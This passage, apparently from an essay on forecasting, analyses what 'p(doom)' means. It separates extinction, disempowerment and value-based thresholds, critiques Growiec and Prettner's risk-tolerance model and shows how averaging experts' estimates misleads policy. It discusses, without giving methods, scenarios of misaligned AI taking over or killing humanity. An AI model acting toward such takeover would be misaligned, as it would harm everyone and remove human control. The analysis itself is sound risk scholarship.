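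Separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment also show which objections matter. *Levels of Doom* points out that if an AI cared just enough about humans to keep them alive, many arguments for expecting extinction would still be good arguments for expecting disempowerment. Showing only that AI would keep humans alive therefore lowers the probability of extinction but may raise the probability of disempowerment.

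But these three outcomes don't cover all the test futures. A forecaster would have to add a question about whether the machines can feel to separate A from B, one about consent for D, and another about human tyranny for E. F needs a question about value, so a list that includes it can't be purely descriptive. When outcomes overlap, as extinction and disempowerment do in D, the forecaster can't simply add their probabilities. And few people can give meaningful estimates for a dozen unlikely outcomes.

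A much easier remedy is to state the value threshold. Liron Shapira, the Doom Debates host, did this when he asked a guest how likely it is that, in a couple of decades, the future will hold less value than the past. The guest said 75%, and Shapira said about 50%.

This threshold is low. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and a steady population of eight billion with lifespans of 80 years would add another 100 billion lives in a thousand years. So C and F would pass if their people's lives were at least as good as past lives and humanity lasted long enough. A would fail unless past suffering, including that of animals, outweighed past happiness, because an empty future would then be better than the past. B would pass for Ruth and fail for Ivan. The threshold is therefore only part of the value judgment, because the speaker also has to say whose lives count and what makes them good.

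### From a number to a policy

An official usually has to compare the futures a policy makes more likely with those it makes less likely. Suppose a government considers taking sole control of advanced AI, and that this would change the forecast Ruth and Ivan share by lowering the probability of A from 8% to 4%, raising that of the dictatorship in E from 5% to 11%, and lowering that of G from 25% to 23%. The chance that no humans are left would fall from 25% to 21%, but Ruth's p(doom), if she counts only nearly worthless futures, would rise from 13% to 15%. An official who saw only the chance that no humans are left would favour the policy, while one who saw only Ruth's p(doom) would oppose it.

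Growiec and Prettner show how much depends on the value assigned to each outcome. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether humanity should build transformative AI. If AI never takes over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If a well-aligned AI takes over, it might grow by 30%. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and the future is worth zero. The planner accepts the gamble as long as

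(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀, or equivalently p < 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

where p is the chance of doom if AI takes over, W₁ is human welfare under aligned AI, and W₀ is human welfare without a takeover.

Welfare depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. Under the preferred assumption, those benefits approach a ceiling, and the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. If each doubling of consumption is always worth the same, there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts up to 45%. Changing this assumption therefore raises the tolerable risk about 160-fold, even if expectations about AI stay the same.

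The 0.28% also depends on the break-even point, the level of consumption at which life is just worth living, which the model equates with bare subsistence. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the break-even point would be one dollar a year, which is far too little to live on. The results also imply that people have already reached more than 99% of the highest possible wellbeing, so faster growth can add almost nothing to it. If people consumed only 47 times the break-even amount, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9%.

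The planner counts only human consumption, so A and B are both worth zero. Freedom doesn't count in itself, so a well-fed population under the dictator in E is worth as much as a free one. The planner also discounts the future by 3% a year, which gives welfare a century from now about a twentieth of the weight of welfare today and makes distant galaxies nearly irrelevant. The paper's verbal definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment, but its calculation treats every case of doom as extinction. An official who compared the 0.28% limit with a p(doom) that included C would therefore be counting C's comfortable inhabitants as dead.

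A published p(doom) also usually accounts for the chance that AI never takes over, whereas the limit applies to the risk of doom once AI has taken over. In Growiec and Prettner's illustration of the superforecasters' 0.38%, AI takes over in 2% of cases, and 19% of those end in doom. The planner would therefore compare the 19% with the limit, even though the 0.38% looks close to it.

Their main recommendation, to spend far more on AI safety, depends less on these choices. Even without a ceiling on wellbeing, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Actual spending is close to zero by comparison, so the planner could care much less about extinction and still want to spend more on safety.

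### Averaging across thresholds

Officials who average experts' estimates of p(doom) to get a single figure may be combining probabilities of different outcomes. Suppose Ruth, using a low threshold for doom, says 13%, while Ivan, using a high one, says 75%. The average is 44%, but neither of them gives a 44% chance to anything they would call doom.

The 44% figure is the expected share of this two-person panel that would call the outcome doom. There is a 13% chance of a future that both Ruth and Ivan would call doom and a 62% chance of one that only Ivan would, so the expected share is 13% + 62% ÷ 2 = 44%. That share depends on who is on the panel. If the officials replaced Ivan with somebody who shared Ruth's values and threshold, it would fall to 13%, although the forecast was the same.

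New evidence can also move the average in a misleading way. Suppose researchers found that the unfeeling machines expected in A would in fact be conscious and flourish, so that A's 8% moved to B. Ruth's p(doom) would fall to 5% and Ivan's would stay at 75%, lowering the average to 40%. A minister might announce that AI had become safer, even though the chance of it killing everyone would still be 15%.

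*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that their typical ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Taking the median instead of the mean wouldn't reveal such a split, and few of the superforecasters' answers on catastrophe were anywhere near their median. It is better to ask every expert about the same described outcomes, average their probabilities, and only then apply a threshold. The officials can then try several thresholds to see whether their decision changes.

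### Whose values should set the threshold

Officials who use an evaluative p(doom) adopt the forecaster's values along with the forecast, often without knowing what those values are. Expertise in AI or forecasting does not give anyone special authority on whether flourishing machines would make up for the loss of humanity.

Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will decide whether to take the gamble. They expect these people to be unusually willing to accept existential risk, and some may also feel forced into it by competition. The public might choose differently. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may tolerate a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to humanity, because a person who dies can leave children behind.

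But the public has no single set of values to consult. A planner who maximises total welfare may want an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, while one who maximises average welfare may want very few people. A third, who cares only about the worst off, would redistribute wealth until everyone had the same amount. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even an AI devoted to human wellbeing would act on values that many humans reject.

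The people who would bear the risk have the strongest claim to set the threshold. In practice, officials who answer to them would set it and publish it so that voters can object. This doesn't protect future generations or conscious AIs, who can't vote, and a majority's consent to a handover wouldn't settle whether the majority may bind everyone else. Officials can make the decision easier by starting with the futures that almost everyone wants to prevent, such as those in which AI kills people. If that risk alone justifies a precaution, they don't need to decide whether C or F is doom.

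### One statement rewritten

Shapira gave about 50% for a future with less value than the past. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that he gives roughly 50% to AI killing all of humanity within our lifetimes. The figures match, but the first is about the value of the future and the second is about an event. They would describe the same futures only if AI killed everyone in nearly every future with less value than the past and in almost no others.

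A statement such as "My p(doom) is 50%" could be rewritten like this, with invented figures:

> By 2050, I expect a 40% chance that AI has killed every human and only unfeeling machines remain, a 5% chance that it has killed every human and conscious AIs are flourishing, a 10% chance of a permanent and miserable human dictatorship, and a 45% chance of something else. I call a future doom if it will hold less value than the past. I count the lives of conscious AIs as much as human lives, and I don't think the way they came to power cancels the value of their future. So I count the 40% and the 10% as doom, but not the 5%. I expect every future in the remaining 45% to hold more value than the past.

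The first paragraph is a forecast, and most of the second is a value judgment. A reader who counts killing everyone as doom, whatever follows, can add the 5% and get 55%. A reader who only wants to know whether AI will kill everyone can leave out the dictatorship and get 45%.
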